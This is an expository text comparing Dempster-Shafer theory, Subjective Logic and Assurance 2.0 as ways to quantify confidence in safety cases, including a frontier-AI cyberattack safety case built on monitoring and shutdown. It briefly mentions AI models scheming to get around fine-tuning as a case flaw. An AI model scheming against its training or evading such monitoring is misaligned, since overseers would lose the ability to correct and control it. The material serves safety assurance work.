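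### Dempster's rule and Yager's rule

Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying their masses. Lohn illustrates it with two witnesses from the board game Clue. Mrs. Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard, and Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. If their reliabilities are independent, there is a 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 chance that both are reliable. But there is only one killer, so this case is impossible. The remaining cases are that only Peacock is reliable (0.2), only Scarlett is (0.15) or neither is (0.05). Dempster's rule divides each of these by their total, 0.4, which gives a belief of 0.5 in Mustard's guilt and 0.375 in Plum's, with 0.125 left as ignorance.

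Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigns the product to the outcomes their two sets share. The conflict, K, is the sum of the products whose sets share no outcomes. The rule discards these products and divides the rest by 1 − K. Ronald Yager's rule instead adds K to the mass assigned to ignorance and leaves the other products unchanged.

Lohn applies both rules to two imaginary experts who are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe. In the first case, the rest of each expert's triplet is ignorance, giving [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Neither expert has evidence against catastrophe, so they do not conflict. Their combined ignorance is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the remaining 0.32 supports catastrophe. Under both rules, belief is 0.32 and plausibility is 1.

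Now suppose neither expert has any ignorance, so the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The product of their support for catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and for no catastrophe it is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The conflict is 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29. Under Yager's rule, belief is 0.03 and plausibility is 0.32. Under Dempster's rule, both are 0.03/0.71, or about 0.042.

| Rest of each expert's triplet | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule |
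|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | [0.32, 0, 0.68] | [0.32, 0, 0.68] |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | [0.042, 0.958, 0] | [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, then 30% reliability | [0.078, 0.419, 0.503] | [0.076, 0.408, 0.516] |

How the analyst fills in the rest of the triplet affects belief much more than the choice of rule does. The experts' 15% and 20% become 32% in one case and about 4% in another, which is a good reason to ask them the additional questions.

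The 4% is lower than either expert's own figure because Dempster's rule counts each report as separate evidence against catastrophe. Lohn notes that Bayes' theorem gives the same answer, but this is true only if both experts started from even odds. Suppose instead that both initially put catastrophe at 1%, and that independent evidence raised one's estimate to 15% and the other's to 20%. Each would then have found strong evidence for catastrophe, and Bayes' theorem would put the combined probability at about 81%. A triplet without ignorance does not include the experts' starting probabilities, so an analyst who applies Dempster's rule to it could treat evidence for catastrophe as evidence against it.

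Yager's rule has a different weakness: with three sources, the result can depend too much on the order in which the analyst combines them. Suppose two experts are certain of catastrophe and a third is certain that it won't happen. If the analyst combines the two who agree and then adds the third, the result is total ignorance. If the analyst starts with two who disagree, their conflict becomes ignorance, and adding the other expert who predicts catastrophe makes the result certain catastrophe.

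### When experts share evidence

Both rules assume that the sources are independent. If the 15% expert in the full-ignorance case submits the same report twice, Dempster's rule raises belief in catastrophe from 0.15 to about 0.28. Ten copies would raise it to 0.80, although the copies add no evidence. Combining the reports of the developer and auditor who ran the same tests would produce the same error.

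Overlap between bodies of evidence may be hard to see. Smets imagines three witnesses and two colleagues. One colleague has combined the reports of witnesses 1 and 2, and the other has combined those of witnesses 2 and 3. If you apply Dempster's rule to the colleagues' conclusions, you count witness 2 twice. You could avoid this by combining the three original reports, if you had them. If you know only that the colleagues shared some evidence, Smets suggests considering every belief function that both could have reached by adding further evidence, and choosing the one that commits you to the least. In 2000 this method was available only for special cases.

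Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling when two experts have read the same articles but disagree about what they show. With equal weights, the analyst multiplies the square roots of the experts' figures for C, does the same for N and I, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For the experts with 30% reliability, this gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7]. Ignorance stays at 0.7, as it should if the second expert had no new evidence, whereas Dempster's rule cut it to about 0.5.

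In the full-ignorance case, pooling gives a belief of 0.17 and Dempster's rule gives 0.32. AI experts' evidence is probably neither fully shared nor fully independent, since they read many of the same papers but also have experience of their own. Neither method measures how much evidence they share. Pooling also handles zeros badly. If one expert reports no evidence against catastrophe, the pooled N is zero, however much evidence against it the other expert has.

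### Zadeh's two doctors

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh devised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule. One doctor gives a 99% chance that a patient has a brain tumour and a 1% chance of meningitis. Another, equally reliable, gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of meningitis. Meningitis is the only diagnosis that both doctors allow, and the product of their masses for it is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The other 0.9999 is conflict, which Dempster's rule discards. The rule then divides 0.0001 by 0.0001, so belief in meningitis is 1, even though both doctors considered it very unlikely.

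Defenders of the rule can reply that the inputs cause the problem. The first doctor gives concussion a mass of zero and assigns no mass to ignorance, which rules concussion out completely. The second doctor rules out a tumour in the same way. If both doctors are infallible, meningitis is the only possibility left. Bayes' theorem gives the same result from the same figures.

The result changes if the analyst allows for mistakes by the doctors. Suppose each doctor is 90% reliable, so 10% of each doctor's mass goes to ignorance. Dempster's rule then gives a belief of about 0.47 to a tumour, 0.47 to concussion and 0.01 to meningitis, with 0.05 left as ignorance. This is a sensible summary of two confident doctors who contradict each other. The example is therefore a weak argument against the rule, but it shows the danger of applying the rule to experts who claim no ignorance. Yager's rule would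 leave almost all the mass as ignorance even with the original figures.

In Smets's version, the transferable belief model, the analyst does not divide by 1 − K but assigns the conflicting mass to the empty set, which contains none of the listed outcomes. Under what Smets called the open-world assumption, this mass allows for the possibility that the true outcome is not on the list. Zadeh's patient, for example, might have a fourth condition. The mass can also simply measure how much the sources disagree. Leaving room for unlisted outcomes is appealing for AI because a developer may not have thought of every way a model could cause harm.

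Leaving out the division also has a drawback, which *Dempster-Shafer Belief Function* (2017) shows with two independent experts who each assign belief 0.7 to a claim and 0.3 to its opposite. Their combined belief in the claim falls to about 0.5, although they agree. Belief in the opposite falls further, to about 0.1, so the claim is stronger relative to its opposite but weaker in absolute terms. The remaining 0.4 is conflict, which is assigned to the empty set. Two experts can therefore produce conflict just because each is unsure, so mass on the empty set is an unreliable sign that an outcome is missing.

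The open-world version doesn't solve Zadeh's problem at the point of decision either. To turn masses into probabilities for a decision, Smets divides by one minus the mass on the empty set. This brings back the step he had removed, so meningitis again has a probability of 1. With his version, though, a decision-maker who looks at the masses first will see a conflict of 0.9999 and can ask for another examination.

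### Pearl's criticisms and the replies

The computer scientist Judea Pearl had a more basic objection. *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (Pearl, 1990) interprets belief in a claim as the probability that the evidence proves it. In the die example, you can be sure of a star only if the roll lands on the star you have seen, so belief in a star is 1/6. Pearl argues that people usually want the probability that the claim is true. An engineer repairing a circuit needs to know which part is probably faulty, and could waste money by considering only what the evidence proves.

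One of his examples shows what can go wrong. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter doesn't know, so he tosses a fair coin and guesses ham on heads and turkey on tails. Paul's chance of winning is 1/2 whatever the sandwich is. But neither side of the coin guarantees a win, so Paul's belief in winning is 0, and its plausibility is 1. If Mary tells Paul which sandwich she made, he knows which side of the coin guarantees a win, and his belief rises to 1/2 whether she says ham or turkey.

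Pearl calls this the spoiled sandwich effect. If two opposite assumptions each lead to a belief of 1/2, the belief without either assumption should also be 1/2. Someone who acted on belief alone might pay Mary for information that could not help. The effect is the reverse of the dilation in White's coin example, where either label widened the interval.

Pearl also found that belief functions cannot represent some common kinds of partial knowledge. Every belief function corresponds to a credal set, but many credal sets have no matching belief function. The two safeguards from the earlier example each fail 1% of the time and may or may not fail together. The lower probability that neither fails is 98%, so that outcome must have a mass of 0.98. Representing the two known failure rates requires four more masses of 0.01 each, for a total of 1.02. Masses cannot add up to more than 1, so no belief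 function fits. This is a serious limitation for safety cases, which often depend on how several safeguards might fail together.

His best-known example, the three prisoners, concerns updating. In Shafer's telling, Art, Bob and Carl are in prison, and each has a 1/3 chance of being the one executed. Art persuades the guard to name another prisoner who will go free, and the guard names Carl. The guard had to name Carl if Bob is the condemned man, but could have named either Bob or Carl if Art is, and nobody knows how he would choose. Let q be the probability that he would name Carl if Art is condemned. By Bayes' theorem, Art's chance of execution is now q/(1 + q), which is 1/3 if q is 1/2 and can be anything from 0 to 1/2.

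Dempster's rule gives 1/2 for both belief and plausibility. It moves all of Art's original 1/3 to whichever answer the guard gives, as if the guard had been certain to give it. Art's belief that he will die therefore rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever prisoner the guard names, and the result no longer reflects his ignorance about the guard.

Shafer, in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, replied that the puzzle is also a problem for Bayesians. Anyone who simply updates on "Carl will go free" gets 1/2 too. The correct calculation requires a protocol, a description of how the guard decides what to reveal. Without evidence about q, Art cannot make a good Bayesian argument. This fairly answers the charge that only belief functions lead to trouble. But a Bayesian with no evidence about q could report the range from 0 to 1/2, while Dempster's rule produces a precise figure. The problem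 could easily arise in AI safety, since a developer who chooses which test results to publish is in the guard's position.

Shafer also argued that Dempster's rule does not suit the puzzle, because the puzzle depends on a permanent link between who will die and whom the guard may name. In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl asked for a precise test that would exclude the three prisoners puzzle and still allow practical uses of the rule.

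Smets rejected the premise that belief and plausibility are bounds on an unknown probability. If they aren't bounds, no range of possible values is hidden when the gap between them closes. Pearl thought that this reply removed the theory's only connection to experience. The computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern instead proposed changing the updating rule to update every probability distribution compatible with the belief function, which restores Art's range from 0 to 1/2. Pearl objected that updating on evidence one piece at a time can then give a different result from updating on all of it together. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) keeps belief functions but drops Dempster's rule, and argues that most of Pearl's criticism then no longer applies, though a point about updating still does.

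Even Pearl thought belief functions were a good language for describing evidence. Someone who says "I think so, but I'm only 20% sure" usually expects listeners to become more confident, not to lower their estimate to 20%. The triplet [0.2, 0, 0.8] expresses this well. Pearl advised treating such statements as evidence and combining them with a prior probability before making any decision.

### Collapsing a triplet to a probability

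Someone who has to choose between two actions may want a single probability, and there are several ways to get one from a triplet. Lohn uses C/(C + N), which divides the ignorance between the two answers in proportion to the evidence for each. Smets divides each mass equally among the outcomes in its set, which gives C + I/2 when there are two outcomes. He called the result a pignistic probability, from a Latin word for a bet.

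| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | C/(C + N) | Pignistic probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Sceptics: [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.0005 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Concerned group: [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.0005 | 0.999 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| High ignorance: [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 15% expert, no evidence against: [0.15, 0, 0.85] | 0.15 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |

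Lohn offers the high-ignorance triplet as one possible meaning of the concerned group's 0.25, but the pignistic rule converts that triplet to about 0.50. The rule also reduces the gap between the two groups' hypothetical triplets from a factor of 250 to a factor of two.

The formula C/(C + N) works reasonably well for the die, because half the sides are visible. It is much less convincing when C and N add up to 0.004, because the result then depends entirely on the ratio of two tiny amounts of evidence. It also gives catastrophe a probability of 1 for the 15% expert who has no evidence against it. For complete ignorance it gives no answer, because it divides zero by zero. Lohn compares ignorance in this formula to a prior of 0.5, but such a prior would move the high-ignorance triplet close to 0.5.

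The pignistic rule has a more careful justification. Smets supposes that one of two friends will visit, a fair coin decides which, and you must buy a drink in advance. You could convert your beliefs about each friend's taste into probabilities and then average the probabilities, or you could average the beliefs and then convert the result. If the two methods must agree, and two minor conditions hold, equal division is the only possible rule. C/(C + N) fails this requirement. It gives 0.25 for the high-ignorance triplet and 0.5 for [0.5, 0.5, 0], which average 0.375, but it gives about 0.5 for the average of the two triplets. Smets (2005), in *Decision making in the TBM*, argues that anyone who accepts expected utility theory must accept the requirement.

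However, the probabilities from the pignistic rule depend on how the analyst lists the outcomes. In Smets's example, a power-plant guard sees two unfamiliar alarms. One means that a circuit is in state C1 or C2, and the other means that a second circuit is in state D1, D2 or D3. The guard's probabilities are 1/2 for C1 and 1/3 for D1. The guard then learns from the manual that C1 and D1 always occur together, but the probabilities remain 1/2 and 1/3. Smets accepts this because the guard's belief in each is zero and only the betting probabilities depend on the list. The even prior for Model B had the same weakness. If an analyst divides "no catastrophe" into two outcomes, the high-ignorance triplet gives catastrophe a probability of 0.33 instead of 0.50. *A new probabilistic transformation of belief mass assignment* (2008) proposes one alternative to the pignistic rule.

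Pearl doubted that decisions based on pignistic probabilities would be sound. Using them fixes the sandwich example, where Paul's probability of winning is 1/2 before and after Mary speaks, but not the three prisoners problem, where Art's probability of execution still rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever the guard answers.

Pearl's own method requires a prior. The analyst multiplies the prior odds of catastrophe by (C + I)/(N + I), the ratio of the two plausibilities. For the high-ignorance triplet, this ratio is 0.997/0.999, so priors of 50% and 1% stay at about 50% and 1%. The method makes it clear that the final probability comes almost entirely from the prior. But the triplet [0.499, 0.5, 0.001], which has plenty of evidence on both sides, has almost the same ratio, so an analyst who kept only the ratio could not distinguish ignorance from balanced evidence.

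## Subjective Logic and confidence in safety arguments

Pearl's method of turning a triplet into a probability needs a prior, which the triplet does not contain. Subjective Logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang began developing in the 1990s, adds a prior to the triplet. It also has rules for carrying ignorance from one claim to the next, which safety engineers have used to calculate how much confidence a safety case deserves.

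### Opinions and projected probability

In Subjective Logic, an opinion about a claim has four parts:

- belief (b) = the weight of evidence for the claim
- disbelief (d) = the weight of evidence against it
- uncertainty (u) = the remaining weight, which expresses ignorance
- base rate (a) = the probability assumed before any evidence specific to the case

The first three add up to 1, like Lohn's triplets. The base rate determines how to collapse the opinion into a point estimate, called the projected probability:

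projected probability = b + a × u

If u is 0, the opinion is an ordinary probability. If u is 1, it is vacuous and its projected probability is the base rate. With a base rate of 0.5, the formula gives the same answer as Smets's pignistic rule.

An analyst can calculate an opinion from r observations that support the claim and s that count against it. The calculation also uses a prior weight, which is usually 2 for a claim that is either true or false:

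- b = r/(r + s + 2)
- d = s/(r + s + 2)
- u = 2/(r + s + 2)

Suppose the claim is that the next dangerous request will cause a failure, and the base rate is the 1% failure rate of earlier models.

| Evidence | b | d | u | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: 10 failures in 1,000 tests | 0.010 | 0.988 | 0.002 | 1% |
| Model B: no tests | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1% |
| Model B: 1 failure in 1 test | 0.333 | 0 | 0.667 | 34% |
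| Model B: no failures in 100 tests | 0 | 0.980 | 0.020 | 0.02% |

Both models start with a projected probability of 1%, but the uncertainty u is 0.002 for Model A and 1 for Model B. The range from the belief b to b + u is the interval that Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model gives with two unseen observations. The base rate determines which point in that interval is the projected probability.

The last two rows show a weakness of the usual prior weight. A single failure raises Model B's estimate from 1% to 34%, and 100 clean tests lower it to 0.02%, because the record of earlier models counts for no more than two tests. With a prior weight of 100, the same results would give about 2% and 0.5%. The weight usually equals the number of possible outcomes, as *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) explains,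 so it does not reflect how much anyone knows about the base rate.

### Trust, fusion and conjunction

Suppose the developer of Model A publishes its test results, and a regulator's opinion that the developer is trustworthy has belief 0.8, disbelief 0.05 and uncertainty 0.15. The regulator can discount the results as Lohn did for an unreliable expert, here by multiplying belief and disbelief by 0.8. The opinion about Model A changes from (0.010, 0.988, 0.002) to (0.008, 0.790, 0.202). Its uncertainty is about 100 times as large, but the projected probability is still 1% because the test results and the base rate agree. With a base rate of 0.5, a common default, the projected probability would rise to about 11%.

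This rule treats distrust of a source the same as ignorance about it, since both add to the uncertainty. A regulator who suspected the developer of hiding failures might want distrust to count as evidence of danger, which would require a different rule.

Fusion combines several opinions about the same claim. Cumulative fusion is for independent sources and in effect adds up their observations. If an outside auditor runs 1,000 new tests on Model A and also finds 10 failures, the uncertainty falls from 0.002 to 0.001. If the auditor only repeats the developer's tests, the analyst should use averaging fusion, which leaves the uncertainty at 0.002. *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) reports Jøsang's view that Dempster's rule seems to fail when people apply it to the wrong kind of situation. Subjective Logic therefore has several fusion rules, but the analyst must know how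 far the sources overlap to choose among them.

Conjunction gives an opinion that two independent claims, x and y, are both true. If each has a base rate of 0.5, the formulas are:

- belief = b(x)b(y) + [b(x)u(y) + u(x)b(y)]/3
- disbelief = d(x) + d(y) − d(x)d(y)
- uncertainty = u(x)u(y) + 2[b(x)u(y) + u(x)b(y)]/3

The new base rate is 0.25, and the new projected probability is the product of the original two. Suppose a safety case requires both a filter and a monitoring system to work, and the opinion about each is (0.9, 0, 0.1). The opinion that both work is then (0.87, 0, 0.13).

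Suppose nobody has any evidence about the monitoring system, so the opinion about it is vacuous. The conjunction is then (0.30, 0, 0.70), which puts belief that both safeguards work at 0.30 even though there is no evidence that the monitoring system works. Multiplying the two beliefs would have given 0. The extra belief comes from the monitoring system's base rate of 0.5, so the formula counts an assumption as if it were evidence. In a safety case, this could make an untested safeguard look partly tested.

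### From evidence to the top claim

Herd, Kelly and colleagues apply these rules to a whole safety argument. In their example, a top claim depends on two others. The first is that the developer has dealt with a certain hazard. Two separate arguments support it, but only one has any evidence yet. The second claim is true if either of two protective measures works.

Each link in the argument is also assigned an opinion about how well the conclusion follows from its support. If the support is sound, the opinion about the conclusion is (0.95, 0, 0.05). If the support is unsound, the conclusion counts as false. In the example, the opinions about the three pieces of evidence are (0.9, 0, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

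| Claim | Method | Result with this evidence | Result with perfect evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First argument about the hazard | Evidence 1 | (0.86, 0, 0.14) | (0.95, 0, 0.05) |
| Second argument about the hazard | No evidence | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Hazard dealt with | Fusion | (0.82, 0, 0.18) | (0.91, 0, 0.09) |
| First measure works | Evidence 2 | (0.76, 0.10, 0.14) | (0.95, 0, 0.05) |
| Second measure works | Evidence 3 | (0.57, 0.30, 0.13) | (0.95, 0, 0.05) |
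| At least one measure works | Either is enough | (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) | (0.95, 0, 0.05) |
| Top claim | Both are needed | (0.74, 0.05, 0.21) | (0.86, 0, 0.14) |

Each piece of evidence has an uncertainty of 0.10, and the top claim has 0.21. Most of the increase comes from the links, which would leave an uncertainty of 0.14 even if the evidence were perfect. Having two alternative measures helps, because the claim that at least one works is less uncertain than the claim about either measure alone.

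The results depend heavily on the opinions about the links, which Herd and colleagues chose for illustration. By the conversion formulas, (0.95, 0, 0.05) is equivalent to 38 successes and no failures. That would make sense for a test run 38 times, but it is hard to say what would count as a success for a step in an argument. Herd and colleagues suggest using counts where they exist and structured expert judgement elsewhere. They also acknowledge that larger arguments need many more opinions, and that evidence is often not independent, for example when several measurements use the same dataset.

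### Measurements and data from operation

Herd and Burton used discounting to assess how far to trust a measured success rate. They trained an image classifier to recognise German traffic signs and tested it on 480 pictures of construction signs. It recognised 470, or 98%. The corresponding opinion is (0.975, 0.021, 0.004), and a 95% interval for the true rate runs from 95.6% to 99.1%.

They then discounted this opinion according to the classifier's calibration, which is how well its confidence scores match its accuracy. This reduced the lower end of the interval to 94%, which they recommended as a cautious estimate. They also varied the share of driving conditions that the test pictures were assumed to cover. At 90%, the lower end fell to about 70%.

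The discount for coverage makes sense, since results from dry roads may be a poor guide to performance in snow. The discount for calibration is harder to justify. Herd and Burton argue that poor calibration can cause misclassifications, but any that occurred in the test are already counted among the 10 missed signs. They accept that further work is needed to check whether the discounted figures match the real statistical uncertainty.

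A low uncertainty can also hide differences between conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) uses safety contracts, which guarantee certain behaviour as long as certain assumptions hold. Earlier work had treated a single contract with fixed evidence. CUBICS divides operating conditions into situations, such as a rainy night with high wind, and keeps a separate opinion for each. It updates these opinions with new data from operation and combines them into an overall opinion, weighting each situation by its expected frequency. In a test on a system that detects people and vehicles in road images, the separate opinions revealed weak spots and gaps in the data that a single failure rate concealed.

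The same problem could affect Model A. Suppose 50 of its 1,000 tests were in one language and accounted for 8 of the 10 failures. The failure rate is then 16% in that language and about 0.2% elsewhere. If 30% of real requests are in that language, the model will fail about 5% of the time, well above the limit of one failure in 60 uses. The uncertainty of 0.002 does not reflect this, because it depends only on the number of tests, not on how closely they resemble real use.

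*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) describes how to update a safety case while the system is running. Its example is a traffic cone detector that found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106. In each frame, a monitor checks whether the detector has missed too large a share of the nearby cones. While the share stays within the limit, fusion gradually raises confidence in the safety claim, but a violation moves some belief directly to disbelief.

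The penalty deliberately departs from Bayesian updating, in which adding one more missed cone to the test record would lower belief only from 0.9558 to 0.9554. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues wanted a prompt reaction because conditions on the road may no longer match those in the tests. That is a good reason to react strongly, but a Bayesian model that included the possibility of such a change could produce the same reaction. The penalty is simpler to apply, but the resulting belief no longer clearly corresponds to a number of observations.

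### Barrett and colleagues on a frontier AI safety case

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried using ordinary probabilities to assess a safety case for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The case is an argument that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that do not exist yet, so part of the case relies on noticing new ones after release.

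Barrett and colleagues examined the claim that the developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. This requires detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five more days and shutting the model down within one more day. Each step needs two probabilities, one that the evidence supports the claim and one that the reasoning from that evidence is sound. A seventh probability covers the assumption that the steps follow one another without delay.

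They combined the seven numbers in two ways. The product method multiplies them, which assumes they are independent. The sum of doubts method subtracts each number from 1, adds the results and subtracts the total from 1. This gives a lower limit on confidence that holds however the parts are related. With illustrative figures, including a 60% probability that monitoring detects every new attack within a day, the product was about 0.2 and the sum of doubts gave 0.

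Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence. If all seven parts have the same probability, each can have a doubt of at most 0.05/7 under the sum of doubts method, so each must reach 99.29%. Under the product method, each must reach the seventh root of 0.95, or 99.27%. A full safety case has many more parts, and with 70, each would need about 99.93%.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a safety case to show a high probability of safety. Few people could defend 99.3% confidence that executives would shut down a profitable model within a day. But the result applies to arguments in which every part must hold. Barrett and colleagues note that separate arguments for the same claim could raise confidence, and that their methods give more thorough arguments lower confidence because each additional claim reduces the total. The steps may also share staff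 and a budget, so they are unlikely to be independent.

A low total also doesn't show what is wrong. Suppose each of seven claims has a belief of 0.95 and a disbelief of 0.05. The disbelief in their conjunction is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 0.30. If the 0.05 is uncertainty instead of disbelief, the disbelief in the conjunction is 0. In the first case the developer has evidence of faults to fix, and in the second it needs to look for more evidence. Barrett and colleagues recognised that Dempster-Shafer theory can make this distinction, but preferred a simpler method.

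They also found that if monitoring might miss a new kind of attack, someone has to assess the remaining risk, but it is hard to estimate the harm from an attack nobody has imagined. No formula removes this difficulty, and they suggested relying more on the ability to withstand and recover from surprises.

### A panel of language models

The calculation also needs input probabilities. To estimate these, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make forecasts over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers after each round. They replaced the experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds.

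They first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known, and the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the site's own forecasts. They then asked it about eight possible flaws in the cyberattack safety case. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including the possibility that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down. It gave the eighth, that models scheme to get around fine-tuning, a probability of 19%.

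Across ten runs of the whole process, the standard deviation for each flaw was between 4 and 7 percentage points. Barrett and colleagues took this as a sign that the estimates were consistent, and it does suggest that another team could probably reproduce them. But the spread between runs measures how repeatable the estimates are, not how well informed they are. All ten runs used the same model and information, so if the model's training data misrepresented how AI companies behave, every run could repeat the error. In Subjective Logic, the appropriate way to combine the ten results would be averaging fusion, which would not reduce the uncertainty.

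Disagreement within a panel may be more informative. On the Metaculus questions, the panel tended to disagree more when its forecast was wrong, although this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). Barrett and colleagues also drew an interval around each forecast, but they assumed that every forecast was worth ten observations, so the width of the intervals reflects that assumption rather than how much the panel knew about each question.

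### Soundness before probability

Barrett and colleagues took their two formulas from Assurance 2.0, a method for building and judging safety cases. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), its creators, Bloomfield and Rushby, no longer recommend either formula for general use and instead choose a formula according to how the supporting claims are related. One example has three supporting claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

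| Relation between the claims | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, relation unknown | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.61 |
| All needed, each depending on the last | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Each covers an equal share of the concerns | Average | 0.85 |
| The strongest covers everything the others do | Largest | 0.90 |
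| Each addresses the same concerns independently | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 |

In the third row, 0.89 and 0.95 are the confidences in the second and third claims if the earlier ones are true. The table shows that the same three figures can give an overall confidence anywhere from 0.55 to almost 1, depending on judgements about the argument's structure.

The new method does not raise confidence in the seven-day claim. Detection, revision and shutdown must all succeed in turn, and Barrett and colleagues had already defined the later steps as following from the earlier ones. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplying the confidences in the three steps is exactly right here. Those confidences are 48%, 81% and 56%, which gives about 22% for the whole claim.

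An assessor using Assurance 2.0 checks whether the argument is logically sound before assigning any probabilities. Each conclusion must follow from its supporting claims, and the evidence must be strong enough for the assessor to accept those claims as true. At this stage, reviewers also search for objections, called defeaters, and the developer must answer each one or show that the remaining risk is negligible.

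In Assurance 2.0, the assessor deals with evidence against a claim before calculating confidence, so the calculation doesn't need to represent disbelief. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this order makes Dempster-Shafer theory and Subjective Logic unnecessary. In their view, these methods are attempts to judge the logic, the objections and the strength of the argument all at once, whereas ordinary probability can express whatever doubt remains after the objections have been dealt with.

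This approach handles complete ignorance well. An assessor could not accept the claim that the untested Model B is safe, so the safety case would stop there, whatever the failure rate of earlier models. The approach distinguishes less well between degrees of ignorance among the claims that pass. A confidence of 90% might come from long testing or from an expert's impression, and the final calculation treats both the same.

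Assurance 2.0 includes a separate check on how much the evidence contributes. In one example with invented figures, a correct program passes its tests 98.5% of the time and a faulty one passes 33% of the time. A pass raises the probability that the program is correct from about 98.5% to 99.5%, so the tests add little. Comparing the probabilities before and after testing is similar in spirit to Keynes's distinction between the balance and weight of evidence. The assessor uses this comparison to decide whether to accept the evidence, but passes only the final probability up the argument.

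### Objections to putting numbers on confidence

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 methods for quantifying confidence in safety arguments, including some based on Dempster-Shafer theory and Subjective Logic. They altered the inventors' published examples and found that all 12 methods could give implausible results.

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss several of these cases. In one, confidence in the conclusion stays high even though one of the 20 supporting claims is weak, because the other 19 are strong. In another, averaging two claims with confidences of 95% and 50% gives 72.5%, but splitting the stronger claim into ten parts, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. In a third, a system is argued to be safe because its developers have eliminated every hazard on a list. When confidence that the list is complete falls from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in safety falls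 only from about 90% to 86%.

Bloomfield and Rushby answer the first case by saying that an assessor would reject the weak claim before calculating anything. In the third, Assurance 2.0 multiplies the result by the confidence that the list is complete, which would reduce it to 0.009%. These are good answers for extreme cases, but an average can still hide a claim that is barely good enough to accept, although Bloomfield and Rushby hope the calculation will draw attention to it. On the second case, they reply that evidence split into ten parts would support each part less strongly. That is true when one set of tests is divided, but a developer could also add ten easy claims about minor hazards and give them too much weight.

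Multiplication can also produce too low a confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a program with 95% confidence from testing and 90% from an independent analysis of its code, which together give 99.5%. If the assessor is only 90% confident that the two methods are adequate and independent, multiplying by that figure lowers the result to about 89.5%. Yet if the only doubt is about independence, testing alone would still justify 95%, so adding the second method should not have lowered confidence.

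Graydon and Holloway also found that the inventors usually demonstrated their methods on examples instead of testing them in controlled experiments or against historical records. Much of the later work has the same limitation. CUBICS includes an artificial case with known failure rates, which can test whether its estimates for a component are accurate, but not whether safety cases with higher calculated confidence lead to fewer accidents.

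Practitioners are sceptical too. In a study of 19 people who work with safety cases, 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a number. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks, which model how claims depend on one another, and found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) object in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* that a number does not show how someone arrived at it. Their alternative has only three values: true, false and uncertain. An assessor calls a basic claim true or false only if the evidence is consistent and clear and comes from trusted sources and sound methods, or if it is safe to treat the claim as an assumption. A conclusion that needs two claims is uncertain if one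 is true and the other uncertain. The conclusion that depends on both the filter with strong evidence and the monitoring system with none would therefore be "uncertain", whereas Subjective Logic gave it a belief of 0.30.

That seems the better answer for an untested safeguard. But a safety case for a frontier model will probably depend on at least one uncertain claim, and the method would then give the same verdict on a nearly complete case and a very weak one. Hafver and colleagues say that assessors should not accept an argument with any remaining uncertainty and should keep improving it. A developer choosing between two imperfect options would still need a way to compare them.

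Better confidence estimates would not fix a badly constructed safety argument. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find significant limitations in the safety cases that AI alignment researchers have proposed, even where they draw on established safety engineering. They recommend applying more methods from other safety-critical industries.

Bloomfield and Rushby also let a developer include a probability in the claim. For example, a developer could claim that Model A fails less than once in 60 uses, and separately state its confidence in that claim. The failure rate then describes the risk, while the confidence reflects how well the developer knows that rate. An assessor who initially treated all failure rates as equally likely would be about 94% confident in the claim after Model A's 1,000 tests. Any confidence in such a claim about Model B would have to come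 from the record of earlier models.

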